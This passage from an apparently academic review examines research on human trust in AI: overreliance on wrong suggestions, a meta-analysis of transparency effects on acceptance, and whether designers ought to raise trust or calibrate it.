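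Buçinca and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more performed worse on the meals it got wrong, and report no such relationship for the meals it got right. A correlation based only on the AI's wrong suggestions is close to a measure of overreliance. It shows that more trusting people accepted more bad advice, but not that they did worse overall.

The four effects may also not be independent. The article about meals reports a single experiment, so if it supplied more than one of the effects, the same people count more than once and the confidence interval is too narrow. The correlation also doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes. For instance, people who know little about nutrition may trust the AI because they cannot see its errors, and they would make more mistakes than others even if they trusted it less.

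In the experiment with meals, people who trusted the AI more were worse at rejecting its wrong suggestions, so a higher trust score does not always mean better judgement.

### Acceptance of an AI compared with a person

If transparency mostly makes people more willing to accept AI, studies of acceptance should show that effect. Li and colleagues analysed 287 effect sizes from 136 studies and included two kinds of transparency. Input transparency means people can see what data the AI uses, and process transparency means they can see how it works.

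| | Effects with this kind of transparency | Difference in acceptance (d) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transparency | 76 | .143 | −.01 to .29 | .062 |
| Process transparency | 7 | −.255 | −.62 to .11 | .165 |

Both estimates control for the other features of the AI, the task, the users and the study, and the intervals were calculated from the published standard errors. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level. Acceptance was somewhat higher when people could see the inputs. Process transparency is closer to an explanation, and its estimate is negative but is based on only seven effects. Taken at face value, the interval for process transparency excludes a rise of .40, the equivalent of Atf and Lewis's average correlation between explainability and trust.

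The two figures measure different things, though. Li and colleagues included only studies that compared an AI with a person doing the same job, and each effect size is the response to the AI minus the response to the person. Suppose patients rate their willingness to accept a diagnosis at 4.5 from an AI and 5.0 from a doctor, with a standard deviation of 1. The effect is −.5, even though 4.5 may be a high score. If an explanation raises the AI's rating to 4.8, the effect becomes −.2. If the researchers also describe the doctor's reasoning and both ratings rise by .3, the effect stays at −.5 and doesn't reflect the increased trust in the AI.

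The outcome also combines attitudes with behaviour. The transparency estimates compare different studies, most of which were designed to test something other than transparency. Studies in which participants are told what data an AI uses may differ from the rest in ways the analysis does not capture.

Overall reluctance to accept AI was small (d = −.15). The largest increase in acceptance (.475) occurred when people believed the AI was more capable than humans at the task, which is a sensible response if the belief is correct. Reliability made no detectable difference (−.078, p = .28). Neither result shows whether people accepted the right outputs, because someone who accepts every output and someone who accepts only the good ones can both score highly on willingness to use an AI.

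### Whether raising trust is a good aim

Researchers disagree about how findings on trust should be used. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat them as a neutral tool for raising or lowering trust as a design requires. But the designer decides how much trust is required, and a company that earns money when people use its system has a reason to seek more trust than the system deserves. The malevolent systems Hancock warns about are an extreme case of the same problem.

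Atf and Lewis use Dwyer's terms to distinguish trust enforcement, where designers present selected information to make people trust a system, from trust empowerment, where designers provide all the relevant information and let people decide. They criticize explanation methods whose only purpose is to create trust. They also cite Rudin and colleagues, who argue that a model people can understand may just as well lead to distrust, and that it is valuable because it lets them judge for themselves.

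The distinction is hard to apply because every display leaves something out, and a selective display could help people most, for instance if it showed only the cases in which the AI was unsure. Showing everything can also lower trust, as it did among the disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study. Researchers can still distinguish the two kinds of trust by measuring how often people follow right and wrong advice. If designers have empowered people, an explanation should make them less likely to follow wrong advice, as under design A. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice works as enforcement, whatever the designers intended.

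Ayoub and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in a model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis take this as a warning about relying on incorrect information, but it is worrying only if the model was wrong about the false claims, since people were right to trust predictions that correctly identified them as false.

They suggest that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, which they can control directly, even if users don't trust the system immediately. This avoids manipulating users, but a trustworthy system doesn't help people who don't use it. For example, the soldiers who never used the SWORD robot in the field got no benefit from it, however well it worked.

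The main argument for raising acceptance is that people can make worse decisions when they reject good advice from AI, and some of the experiments support it. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but participants who saw its answers were right less than half the time. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by following it every time. In the experiment with meals, the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, and participants would have chosen the right ingredient more often by always following it than they did with any version of the interface. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that AI can only benefit people widely if they are willing to accept it.

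The beer reviews are a counterexample, because people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and would have been right only 84 per cent of the time if they had always followed the AI. More acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than its users and they cannot tell which outputs to reject, but otherwise it can lead them to accept errors they would have caught.

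The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. The doctors in the earlier example follow 60 right labels and 10 wrong ones, and reject 20 right ones. If following a wrong label does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one, their total harm is 20 + 10c. If they followed every label, it would be 20c, which is lower when c is less than 2 and higher when c is more than 2. Under design A the harm is 8 + 6c, which is lower than under the doctors' current practice whatever c is.

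Even if accepting an AI's output more often helps today, it may not keep helping. An AI can become less accurate when it is used on new kinds of cases or when its developers change it, and people who have stopped checking its output will be slow to notice. A hospital that wants doctors to use a good system more could tell them how accurate it is compared with doctors working alone, and update them when that changes. That would raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, whereas a persuasive explanation might raise trust in both.
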